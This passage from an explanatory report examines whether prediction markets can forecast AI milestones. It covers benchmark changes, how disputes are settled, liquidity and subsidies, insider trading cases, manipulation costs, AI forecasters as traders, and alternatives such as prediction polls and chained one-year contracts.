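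A ranking of this kind can't show how fast AI is improving, because every company could make great progress without changing the order. Polymarket's contract on whether any model will reach a stated Arena score has a similar weakness, because the result depends partly on how Arena sets its scale. Only the differences between scores affect the predicted votes, so adding 100 points to every model's score would leave those predictions unchanged. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* shows about $95,000 in trades on the Polymarket contract, around 1% of the amount on Kalshi's end-of-year contract.

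### Benchmarks that change before the contract ends

A contract on a set of test questions avoids the problem of a moving scale, as long as the questions stay the same. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected edition of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. Its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43, so a model now needs 22 correct answers instead of 26 to pass the halfway mark. If Manifold's contract on beating o3's old FrontierMath score had run past the update, settling it would have meant comparing results from two different sets of problems.

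OpenAI had been the main supporter of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, but in February 2026 it published an audit and announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, so a perfect programmer could score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model might therefore have met a contract's 90% threshold by remembering the expected answers.

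The result can also depend on the test set-up. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system in unfamiliar, game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which erases the model's reasoning after each move, and 99.9% in one that preserves it. Business Standard stresses that both runs used the same model. If a contract paid for a score of at least 85% and didn't name the set-up, both sides could cite a genuine result. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that other developers had no access to the set-up behind the higher score. The difference also matters for forecasting practical ability, since a working assistant would normally keep its notes.

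Combined indexes change more often. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, replaced three older tests in its Intelligence Index with newer ones. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50. The change would have made a contract written a month earlier on an index score of 80 much harder to win, although no model had become less capable.

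A contract's author can prevent some of these disputes by naming the edition of the test, the set-up and the organisation that must confirm the score, and by saying what happens if the test disappears. Polymarket's two Arena contracts for 2026 differ on this last point. If the ranking closes for good, the score contract settles "no", while the best-company contract uses "another resolution source", according to Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*. The first rule is clear but lowers the contract's price, because the website might close even if AI keeps improving. The second requires someone to choose a replacement while traders have money at stake.

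Each of these precautions makes the contract narrower. A perfectly specified contract on today's tests may settle without argument in ten years, but the answer may no longer matter to anyone by then.

### Who decides a dispute

On Kalshi, the exchange decides how a contract settles. *TOPMODEL* allows it to open a review of the outcome at its sole discretion. If missing data make it impossible to tell whether an event met the conditions, the exchange works out a fair division of the money between the two sides, according to a filing Kalshi made with its regulator.

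Polymarket uses an outside system called UMA to settle contracts. An approved user proposes an outcome, and if someone disputes it, holders of UMA's digital token can vote on the answer. *What to do when prediction markets fail*, by the investment firm a16z crypto, describes a contract with more than $200 million in bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared at a NATO summit in what the BBC and other outlets called a suit, and the contract first settled "yes". Token holders disputed this, and the outcome changed to "no". The case raised concerns about conflicts of interest.

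On Manifold, the person who wrote the question usually decides how it resolves. The creator of the contract on OpenAI hinting at AGI promised to judge it subjectively and not to trade on it. The creator of the contract on the leading AI company said he would bet on it, but he had less room for judgement because its rule relies on a public ranking.

Polymarket can also issue a "clarification" while people are still trading. Mint's *How a student's surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* describes Hunter Guo, a student in London who bought contracts on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed that it had sold some the previous week. Trading was still open, so Guo expected an easy profit. Polymarket then published a note saying that the sale had to be disclosed before midnight on 31 May, and he lost $35,000. Kalshi issues such notes too,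 and Polymarket defends them as a way to settle contracts consistently with their terms and intended meaning.

AI contracts can have the same problem. A company may reach a milestone internally in November and publish the result in January. If the contract has a December deadline, the judge has to decide whether the achievement or the publication counts. The Olympiad contracts set deadlines for both achieving and reporting results, but a one-line rule on AGI or on beating a grandmaster may not.

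### How settlement risk changes the price

Traders who expect disputes will allow for them, so the price depends on how they think the judge will behave as well as on the milestone. Suppose that whether or not a milestone happens, there is a 15% chance that the contract settles against its plain meaning. The figure is only for illustration. Writing π for the probability of the milestone, and leaving out the cost of waiting, a fair price is

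price = 0.85π + 0.15 × (1 − π) = 0.15 + 0.70π.

The first part is the chance that the milestone happens and the contract pays. The second is the chance that the contract pays even though the milestone doesn't happen. The table also shows the case where mistakes go in only one direction.

| Probability of the milestone | Mistakes in both directions | Only wrong "no" settlements | Only wrong "yes" settlements |
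|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.4 cents | 1.7 cents | 16.7 cents |
| 10% | 22.0 cents | 8.5 cents | 23.5 cents |
| 50% | 50.0 cents | 42.5 cents | 57.5 cents |
| 90% | 78.0 cents | 76.5 cents | 91.5 cents |

Judging errors distort prices most for unlikely milestones. At a probability of 2%, the chance of a mistaken payout accounts for 14.7 cents of the 16.4-cent price, so the price mostly reflects the judge's expected mistakes. Prices also respond less to news, because a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability adds only 7 cents. Someone who studies how a platform settles disputes could then make as much money as someone who studies AI.

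Which mistake is more likely depends on the contract's wording. A rule with many conditions, like Metaculus's, is more likely to produce a wrong "no", because an impressive system can still fail one of them. If people use an announcement contract to forecast AGI itself, the greater danger is a wrong "yes" from a company that claims success too early. Polymarket's price of 12 cents in June implies an upper limit on the chance traders gave to a wrong "yes", because a 15% chance of a mistaken payout would have made the contract worth nearly 15 cents even if AGI were impossible.

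Ordinary calibration studies can't detect this problem, because they compare prices with settlements. In the example, contracts on milestones with a 10% probability trade at 22 cents and 22% of them pay, so the market looks perfectly calibrated. To find the error, a researcher would have to decide independently whether each milestone had happened, and for AGI she would first have to choose a definition.

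## Who would trade on AI milestones, and would they improve the price?

Even a contract with clear terms gives a good forecast only if somebody studies the question and trades on what they find. People traded far more on prediction markets in 2026 than in any earlier year, but very little of that money went to contracts on AI.

### Where the money goes

Monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $2 billion in July 2025 to $53 billion in July 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026). The table sums Pew's monthly figures for January through July 2026.

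| Subject | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | $109.5 billion (80%) | $43.4 billion (58%) |
| Cryptocurrency | $15.7 billion (11%) | $13.2 billion (18%) |
| Politics | $1.6 billion (1%) | $12.5 billion (17%) |
| Everything else | $10.9 billion (8%) | $5.1 billion (7%) |

The football World Cup raised the sports figures in June and July. AI falls under "everything else", along with the weather, the economy and what celebrities will say in public. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi, Polymarket Break Records in $5.9B Week for Prediction Markets* gives a finer breakdown for one week in January 2026, when all of science and technology drew $1.8 million on Kalshi, less than 0.1% of the total.

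Trading on Kalshi's most popular AI contract has hardly grown. PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025) reported $8.1 million in trading on the 2025 "best AI" contract by 28 August 2025. The 2026 version had reached $8.7 million by mid-August. Over roughly the same period, Kalshi's monthly trading on all subjects grew about 46-fold.

Trading volume exaggerates the dominance of sport, because a sports bettor can stake the same $100 on a new match every evening. DeFi Rate's *New Report* describes a report that instead measured the money in open contracts. On Kalshi, contracts on politics, elections and economics together held 2.5 times as much as those on sport. People will evidently leave money in slower contracts when the subject interests them.

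Listing more AI markets would not by itself attract traders. Kalshi and Polymarket had about 34,000 active markets on US elections in 2026, up from 2,300 in 2024. Pew Research Center's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) found that nearly half had less than $1,000 in trades, while 3% accounted for 90% of the money. If thousands of election markets couldn't attract $1,000 each in an election year, a market on a benchmark score in 2031 may not either.

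### Why informed traders need someone to bet against

Every dollar one trader wins on an exchange comes from another trader, and the exchange usually takes a fee. Someone who spends $5,000 worth of time studying an AI milestone can therefore break even only if other traders lose at least $5,000 to her. If only experts trade, each must wonder why another expert is willing to take the other side, and the safest response is not to trade.

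Economists call people who trade for reasons other than information "noise traders." On a football contract, they are fans backing their team. An AI contract has fewer of them, although people who want insurance, such as an illustrator worried about her job, could have the same effect on the market.

More noise trading could make prices better or worse. In a well-known model by the economist Albert Kyle, noise trading lets informed traders bet more before they move the price, which gives them more reason to do research. But noise traders can also push the price away from the truth, and informed traders may lack the money to push it all the way back or be unwilling to take the risk. Asterisk argues that theory and practice both show that more bettors make markets more accurate.

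The best test of this claim does not support it. *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Tetlock, 2008) used TradeSports prices recorded about every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006, for contracts on a single day's sport or share prices. It measured liquidity by the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, the number of contracts on offer, and the amount already traded. The favourite-longshot bias was about as large in liquid contracts as in illiquid ones.

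He then looked at how far prices moved from 50 cents, which shows how much traders think they know. A simple comparison could mislead because people withdraw their offers when they expect news, so Tetlock used activity in unrelated contracts. A busy evening of baseball, for instance, brings people to the site and makes share-price contracts easier to trade, but is unrelated to share prices. In four of his six tests, this added liquidity made prices significantly less informative, and the other two found no clear effect. For example, a share-price contract at 75 cents with a 2-cent gap between buy and sell offers would have been at about 83 cents with a 4-cent gap.

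Tetlock's explanation is that some people post offers and leave them standing while news comes in. Better-informed traders accept those offers, but the price can't fully adjust to the news until the offers are used up. Consistent with this, offers accepted during eventful periods lost money on average for the people who posted them.

We can learn little from these results about nearly empty markets. Tetlock left out contracts with less than $100 in trades or a gap of more than 10 cents between the best offers to buy and sell, and many AI contracts might fail those tests. His contracts also lasted a day and concerned subjects that thousands of people follow. Bürgi and colleagues found that the bias on Kalshi was worst in the least-traded fifth of contracts. Together, these findings suggest that some trading matters a great deal and that further increases matter much less. An AI contract therefore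 needs only enough money on offer to repay a few people for the work of forecasting.

### Paying for a forecast

If noise traders won't supply that money, a sponsor can. The economist Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker for this purpose, the logarithmic market scoring rule, which limits in advance how much the sponsor can lose.

Suppose traders have so far bought Y "yes" contracts and N "no" contracts, each paying $1 if it wins. The market maker keeps track of a cost function,

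C(Y, N) = L × ln(e^(Y/L) + e^(N/L)),

where L is a number that the sponsor chooses. A trader pays the difference between C after her purchase and C before it. The price of one more "yes" contract, if she buys a very small amount, is

price = e^(Y/L) / (e^(Y/L) + e^(N/L)).

Before anyone has traded, Y and N are both zero and the price is 50 cents. Each "yes" purchase raises it. The larger L is, the more contracts it takes to move the price by a given amount.

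The limit on losses follows from the cost function. At the start, C equals L × ln 2, so by the end traders have paid in C(Y, N) − L × ln 2. If the event happens, the sponsor owes Y dollars and loses

Y − C(Y, N) + L × ln 2.

C(Y, N) is always larger than Y, because the logarithm contains e^(Y/L) plus something positive. If the market opens at 50 cents, the loss is therefore always less than L × ln 2, and the same argument works for "no". With L at 10,000, the sponsor can lose at most $6,931, however many people trade. If the market opens at 10 cents and the event happens, the loss can reach L × ln 10, or $23,026.

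The next table shows what a trader can gain from this subsidy if she arrives first, when the price is 50 cents, and buys until the price matches her estimate. The last column is her average profit if that estimate is right.

| Her estimate | "Yes" contracts she buys | What she pays | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4,055 | $2,231 | $201 |
| 70% | 8,473 | $5,108 | $823 |
| 90% | 21,972 | $16,094 | $3,681 |

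The reward grows much faster than the change in the price, so the sponsor pays most for research that overturns the current view. A graduate student might do a few days' reading for $823, but that would not be much to a professional. On a ten-year contract, even the student would earn more by keeping the $5,108 stake in a bank, where 4% a year would yield about $2,450. The subsidy works only if the exchange also pays interest on stakes or the contract is short.

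The market maker also pays the same for a price correction whether it comes from research or a quick reaction to news. If a company publishes a benchmark result, the first trader to read it can collect most of the remaining subsidy by moving the price a few minutes before everyone else. A sponsor who wants to pay for analysis could suspend trading before scheduled announcements, but most AI results aren't scheduled.

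Subsidising 100 AI milestones at this level would cost at most about $693,000. The main difficulty is deciding who should pay, because anyone can read the market price for free. A company planning its investments would rather let a competitor pay. Foundations and governments are more likely sponsors, and a US intelligence agency has already funded SciCast. AI developers have the money and a use for the forecasts, but outsiders might distrust a market that a developer paid for.

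Exchanges could also pay people to post offers, through incentive programmes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates Kalshi, proposed standards for such programmes on 3 December 2026 (Jarvis and Keely, 2026, *CFTC Proposes Prediction Market Incentive, Marketing Rules*). The proposal is part of a package to protect ordinary customers and could affect how freely exchanges can reward traders for using neglected contracts.

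### People who already know

For many AI contracts, the best-informed people work at a few companies. They know how an unreleased model scored and when it will launch. If they traded, the price would reflect that information before it became public.

In *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander argues that insider trading should only make prices more accurate, so it hurts other traders but helps people who want information. Polymarket and Kalshi have made a similar case. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, both exchanges courted people with inside information and described those traders' bets as a "signal".

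The opposing argument is that insiders drive away the people they need to bet against. The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom set out the logic in 1985. In a simple version, an event has a 50% chance, a share k of traders know the outcome, and everyone else buys or sells at random. A dealer who posts offers will lose money to the insiders and must recover it from the others. To break even, the dealer sells "yes" at (1 + k)/2 dollars and buys it at (1 − k)/2.

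| Share of traders who know the outcome | Dealer buys at | Dealer sells at | Average loss for an uninformed trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 cents | 50 cents | 0 cents |
| 10% | 45 cents | 55 cents | 5 cents |
| 50% | 25 cents | 75 cents | 25 cents |
| 100% | 0 cents | 100 cents | Nobody uninformed is left |

With more insiders, each purchase is stronger evidence that the event will happen, so the price moves towards the truth in fewer trades. But uninformed traders lose more on every contract. As they leave, the insiders' share rises and the dealer has to widen the gap between its buying and selling prices again, until nobody trades. A subsidised market maker would keep trading, but the sponsor would then be paying insiders for news that their employer may publish a week later.

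### Cases at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI dismissed an employee after an internal investigation into trading on Polymarket and other sites. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, said in an internal message that the employee had used confidential company information, according to a Wired report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI has not named the employee or identified the trades.

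Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) summarises a wider search of Polymarket's public trading records by Unusual Whales, a financial data firm. The firm flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious around OpenAI events. Thirteen new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. Another new account made over $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return as chief executive after the board removed him in November 2023. The timing doesn't prove insider trading, because an outsider can also open an account and guess well, and a search that starts from successful bets will find some lucky ones.

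CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he used an internal tool to look up the year's most-searched people, then bet on the list weeks before Google published it. The CFTC is also suing him. In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. He says he was just gambling, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

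The events in these reports were product launches, a boardroom dispute and a list of popular searches, not distant AI milestones, and the public would have learned about them soon anyway. Insiders have the greatest advantage on questions like these. OpenAI staff may know what the company will release next month, but they don't know what AI will do in 2036. They may understand the technology better than outsiders do, which would help them make a ten-year forecast, but they can usually trade on that expertise openly. Tolerating insider trading would therefore improve prices most on contracts about events that will soon be public, where an early answer is least valuable.

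Results from an unreleased model are an intermediate case. They can change a sensible forecast for the next year or two, and outsiders cannot see them, so a ban on insider trading does keep useful information out of the price.

### US rules in late 2026

US law allows some trading on private information in these markets. Farmers and oil companies have long used futures to hedge risks they know more about than anyone else, and Croke Fairchild's *Beware the “Duty Free Zone”* (2026) explains that such trading is lawful if they obtained the information properly. It is illegal to misuse information in breach of a duty to the person or company it came from.

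According to Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026), the CFTC must prove under its Rule 180.1 that the information was important and not public, that the trader owed the information's source a duty of trust and confidence before the trade, and that the trader acted with intent or something close to it. Passing the information to someone else who trades can also break the rule. The CFTC's enforcement staff issued an advisory on this in February 2026. They also stated in it that they expect exchanges to police their own customers, according to Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users*.

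An engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement and bets on her employer's next model would probably be breaking the rule. Someone who overhears her on a train and places the same bet may not be breaking it if he has no duty to her company. Similarly, an AI company that trades on its own plans doesn't obviously betray anyone's trust, although the exchange's rules or other laws might prohibit the trade. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* includes options for Congress, so the boundaries may change.

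Enforcement should become easier. On 23 November 2026 the CFTC adopted permanent rules on the data that exchanges and brokers must report about event contracts. National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) notes that the rules come with a guidebook on information identifying traders, and that some requirements don't apply until at least July 2027. Polymarket's main international site is outside CFTC regulation, but its regulated US exchange grew from 4% of the company's trading in January 2026 to 39% in July, according to Pew Research Center. Spagnuolo's case also suggests that using the international site gives traders little protection, since the authorities arrested him in New York even though he is an Italian citizen living in Switzerland.

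### Trading to change the price

Some people may trade to change the price the public sees. In theory, that can make a market more accurate. If a manipulator pays 30 cents for a contract worth 12, anyone who knows better can profit by selling, just as they can when a noise trader overpays. This gives informed traders more reason to follow the market.

Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this in a 2006 laboratory experiment, *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*. They gave some traders a bonus for raising the price, and the other traders knew about it. The manipulators bid higher, but the others allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept, and prices were no less accurate. In a field experiment during the 2000 presidential campaign, the economists Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made random trades on the Iowa exchange, and prices soon returned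 to about their earlier level.

*How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025) reports a more recent and less reassuring experiment, in which Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold. Their effect on prices faded somewhat but was still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities recovered better.

The difference between these results makes sense, because traders in a presidential market know roughly what the price should be and can check it against polls, and the laboratory traders had been told that manipulators were present. Traders in a quiet Manifold market may not notice that the price has changed, or may assume that the buyer knows something. Even on a real-money exchange, a contract on AGI is more like the Manifold markets.

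In a market run by Hanson's rule with L at 10,000, a manipulator who wants to raise the price from 12 cents to 30 cents has to buy 11,451 contracts for $2,288. If the true chance is 12%, they get back $1,374 on average, so the expected cost of more than doubling the displayed chance of AGI is $914, provided nobody trades against them. If others do sell, the manipulator has to keep buying to hold the price up, and the cost depends on how much money the sellers are prepared to commit.

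An AI company raising money could have far more than that at stake. If it is worth $100 billion, a 0.1% rise in its valuation is worth $100 million to its shareholders. A company might want a high price on its own progress, a low one on a rival's, or a low one on dangerous capabilities while lawmakers are considering new rules. Investors who put billions into AI companies probably don't rely on a contract with $78,000 in trades, and there is no well-documented case of an AI company trying to manipulate one of these prices. But the incentive would grow if newspapers and officials started to quote them.

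Readers can guard against distorted prices by checking how long a price has held and how much money it would take to move it. An average over several weeks is harder to distort than one day's price. Sponsors can make prices harder to move by choosing a larger L, although that raises the subsidy in proportion.

### AI systems as traders

Automated forecasters could change much of this, because they make research cheap. They usually consist of a model such as ChatGPT or Claude and a program that guides it through a long research process. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes meeting a founder who claimed that his AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder's company claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, and to have beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

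Alexander believes the founders, but their claims are self-reported, and people whose systems lost money have less reason to discuss it at a conference. A profit also doesn't show that a system forecasts better than the best people. Alexander suggests that the advantage comes partly from speed and diligence. A person might need several hours to find a mispriced contract and work out what it is worth, and can then make only a small bet before the price corrects. An AI system can do this for hundreds of contracts every week.

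Forecasting contests give a fairer comparison, because everyone answers the same questions. On Metaculus, general-purpose models were approaching the combined forecast of the site's users in May 2026 but were well behind its professional forecasters. Systems built for forecasting do better than general-purpose models. Alexander assumes that their design is worth nine months of progress in the underlying models, and on that basis estimates that the best would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale, compared with 36 for the top professionals. The nine-month assumption comes from an estimate that is already about nine months old.

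The Metaculus Cup sets people and AI systems about fifty questions a season. A system from the company Preseen came third in the spring of 2026, behind two people. By the time Alexander wrote, it was 40th in the summer contest. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were in the top ten again, along with two AI systems. With so few questions, luck strongly affects the rankings, so they can't show whether people or AI systems forecast better. The contests test only forecasting. To trade, a system must also decide how much to stake and whether the seller has information it lacks.

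The difference in cost is much clearer. Alexander paid FutureSearch, the company that made the stock-market claim, $8 to estimate the chance that a new project would halve the rate of colds by 2040. Its system consulted 212 sources in five minutes and gave 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and an expert human forecaster gave 5–10%. Nobody will know for years how good these estimates were.

If an automated forecast costs $8, much smaller subsidies could attract traders. With L at only 100, the sponsor can lose at most $69, and a trader who correctly moves the price from 50 to 70 cents can expect to make $8.23. That would just cover the forecast, before fees and the cost of tying up money until the market resolves. A sponsor could run 100 such markets with the same maximum loss as one market with L at 10,000. But each would be very easy to manipulate, since $51 would be enough to move the price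 from 50 to 70 cents.

Without a subsidy, AI traders have little reason to trade in thin markets. They will go wherever other people are losing money, and Alexander expects them to end up competing for the money sports fans lose. The founder with the $2 million told him that he couldn't do it again, because his system had already made the easy profits and rivals were now competing for the rest. On a contract about AI with a few thousand dollars on offer, an automated trader might correct an obvious mistake once and then have no reason to return.

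It's also doubtful how well automated forecasters can predict distant AI milestones. Contests test them on questions about elections and wars that resolve within months, and their designers can use the results to improve them. No comparable results exist for ten-year questions. Alexander asked two systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He did not accept the answers, because the systems have not proved they can forecast such unusual, long-term questions. He admits that this was also the first time their forecasts had seriously challenged his own views.

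Close agreement between two such systems is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately. Many of the systems run on the same few commercial models and draw on the same websites, so they are likely to share mistakes. A hundred automated traders could give a contract a steady price and a narrow gap between buy and sell offers, and a reader might mistake that price for the judgement of a large, well-informed crowd when it was close to the output of one or two models.

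## What else could forecast AI over ten years or more?

A market on a distant AI milestone ties up traders' money and attracts few people who have studied the question. The simplest alternative is to ask forecasters for their probabilities. Researchers have also designed contracts and scoring rules that pay people sooner, but these must use a substitute for the real outcome.

### Prediction polls against markets

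In a prediction poll, forecasters state probabilities and get a score once the answer is known. A formula combines their probabilities into one forecast. Weather forecasters have used such methods for decades, according to Scientific American, but nobody had tested them experimentally on large crowds of non-experts. Researchers were able to do so in a US intelligence agency's geopolitical forecasting tournament, which began in 2011.

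Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, analysed forecasts by more than 2,400 people on 261 events. The researchers randomly assigned people to a market that ranked them by earnings, a poll in which they worked alone, or one in which they worked in teams. The test ran for two ten-month seasons, and teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. After each season the researchers moved the best forecasters to a separate group, so the results don't depend on them.

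In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the market once a formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records, then corrected the result for poor calibration. This comparison is reasonably fair, because a market also gives successful traders more influence. The team polls' lead was largest at the start of long-running questions.

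Unlike the earlier comparison, which favored polls, *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) found no statistically significant difference between markets and team polls. Small groups of elite forecasters beat larger crowds under both methods. The data came from 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions over four years, according to Robin Hanson's *Elite-Only Financial Markets*. Choosing good forecasters may therefore matter more than choosing between a poll and a market.

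*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compared markets and polls using the same people. The researchers had 535 volunteers trade on 113 yes-or-no questions, open for an average of 102 days. Each trader had to state a probability before placing an order. The table shows how accuracy changed as the researchers added each part of their formula. Their Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so the table halves them to match the usual scale.

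| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Average of the most recent fifth only | 0.125 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.109 |
| The same, moved further from 50% | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the market price and the full formula | 0.105 |

To weight the forecasts, the formula gave each forecaster a number between 0.1 and 1 based on their past scores and raised it to the fourth power, so the best forecaster counted 10,000 times as much as the worst. The last step corrected the combined forecast as if it had a calibration slope of 2, which changes 70% to 84%. Dana and colleagues had taken these settings from an earlier year's data, so they did not tune them to the test questions. Most of the improvement came from dropping old forecasts and weighting people by skill.

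The formula's lead over the market price could have been due to chance (p = 0.15). Averaging the formula's forecast with the price gave a clearer improvement over the price alone (p = 0.004), so the traders' stated beliefs contained information that was missing from the price. But the traders could see the market when they stated their beliefs, so the study can't show that a poll without a market would have done as well.

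Beliefs beat prices in the first half of a question's life, scoring 0.116 against 0.136 (lower is better), but prices were slightly ahead in the second half. Tied-up capital is a poor explanation for the early gap, although the timing fits. Having to wait for a payout should make prices poorly calibrated, but most of the beliefs' early advantage came from better distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Dana and colleagues also checked whether the market was losing information from unmatched orders, and this didn't explain the gap either.

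### What a poll can't fix

A forecaster can answer a poll question about 2036 without staking anything, but she has to wait until 2036 for her score. Suppose an organiser pays $1,000 × (1 − Brier score), and a week of reading would correctly move her forecast from 50% to 60%. The reading would improve her expected Brier score by only 0.01, which adds $10 to her expected payment. With interest at 4% a year, $10 in ten years is worth less than $7 today. The organiser can pay her now for taking part or for writing a good explanation, but neither payment depends on whether she is right.

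The formula is also somewhat less useful for ten-year AI questions. Nobody has a track record on them, so the weights have to come from short questions, perhaps on elections and wars, where success is weak evidence of insight into AI. The final step, which moves the combined forecast away from 50%, is risky too, because it assumes that combined forecasts are too close to 50%. If forecasts of AI in 2036 are already too extreme, and events given 70% really have a 60% chance, raising 70% to 84% increases the error from 10 percentage points to 24.

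### How polls have done on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), its report, acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The 2021 forecasts of mathematics scores were also too low.

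The panel's dates for AGI are nevertheless much later than Metaculus's. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from a survey in April and May. On 26 July 2026, each date on Metaculus's list of AGI questions was based on roughly 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | One system passes the four tests for "weakly general" AI | 23 August 2028 |
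| Metaculus users | A system meets the stricter conditions for general AI | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | Most of the expert panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Expert panel | Most of the expert panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Metaculus's easier question could depend on how well an AI plays an Atari game. The gap of more than 20 years between the first and last rows therefore reflects different definitions as well as different opinions about progress.

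The experts' date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and their median probability for that was 80%. If we treat these answers as one person's opinion, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and the date with an even chance is later than 2050. Comparing 2050 directly with a contract price would therefore overstate how soon the panel expects AGI.

If the experts are too pessimistic about benchmarks, we should probably move their date somewhat earlier, but it's unclear by how much. An AI system can score well on programming exercises years before it can do a programmer's whole job, so we can't infer how wrong the panel is about the job from how wrong it is about the exercises.

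Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI earlier after some of the model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. Such revisions are sensible if the models were better than expected. But if the revisions nearly always went in the same direction, outsiders could have improved on the forecast by expecting the next one to do the same.

A forecaster's median date for AGI can also get later without her changing her mind. If she thinks AGI has a steady 10% chance of arriving each year, her median wait is always ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 = 6.6 years, so each year without AGI makes her median date a year later. Her consistency is easier to judge from the probabilities she gives over time for a fixed deadline, such as the end of 2032.

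### A chain of one-year contracts

Several designs keep the incentives of a market but pay traders sooner. One replaces a ten-year contract with a chain of ten one-year contracts. The 2027 contract pays $1 if the milestone happens by the end of that year. Otherwise it pays the 2028 contract's price at that time. Each later contract works the same way until the last one, for 2036, which pays $1 or nothing.

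A trader who buys the first contract at 60 cents gets her money back within a year. At a 4% rate, she gives up 2.4 cents in interest, compared with 29 cents if she held an ordinary contract for ten years. The chain also pays her automatically, so she doesn't have to find a buyer.

Shortening each trader's wait doesn't necessarily remove the distortion in the price. Suppose the buyers who set the price put the chance at 80% and want a 4% annual return. Ignoring early payouts, they will pay 77 cents (0.80/1.04) for the final contract. Traders in the contract before it, who expect to receive 77 cents, will pay 74 cents. The discount compounds over ten contracts, so the first one trades at 54 cents, the same as an ordinary ten-year contract. The exchange can prevent this by paying interest on stakes, and under this design it only has to promise interest one year at a time.

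The larger problem is that traders in the early contracts predict a price. Suppose the first contract costs 60 cents and a trader is confident that the true chance is 30%. In an ordinary market, she could bet 40 cents on "no" and expect to get back 70 cents in 2036. That is a gain of 75%, compared with 48% from the bank.

In the chain, she profits this year only if other traders adopt her view. If she thinks the price has a 5% chance of falling to 30 cents by December, she can expect to make 1.5 cents on her 40-cent stake, or 3.75%. The bank pays more, even before she allows for the risk that the milestone arrives during the year. She could bet against each contract in turn until 2036, but that would tie up her money for as long as the ordinary market would.

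Errors can therefore last for years, especially when prices are too high. A price that is too low may be corrected early, because the milestone can happen at any time and make the open contract pay $1. No similar event corrects a price that is too high until the last contract settles, though news can if traders agree about what it means.

The yearly handover also gives traders a reason to manipulate prices. Suppose someone holds 100,000 expiring contracts and the next contract trades at 12 cents in a market run by Hanson's rule with L at 10,000. Raising that price to 17 cents would earn them $5,000 and, if nobody trades against them, cost only about $97 on average. Basing the payout on the average price over several weeks would make this harder.

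### Contracts on nearer events

Exchanges could instead list contracts on indicators, meaning events in the next year or two that would change a sensible forecast of the distant milestone. These contracts help more when the indicator is closely related to the milestone.

Write I for an indicator that settles in 2028 and M for a milestone in 2036. Then

P(M) = P(I) × P(M if I) + P(not I) × P(M if not I).

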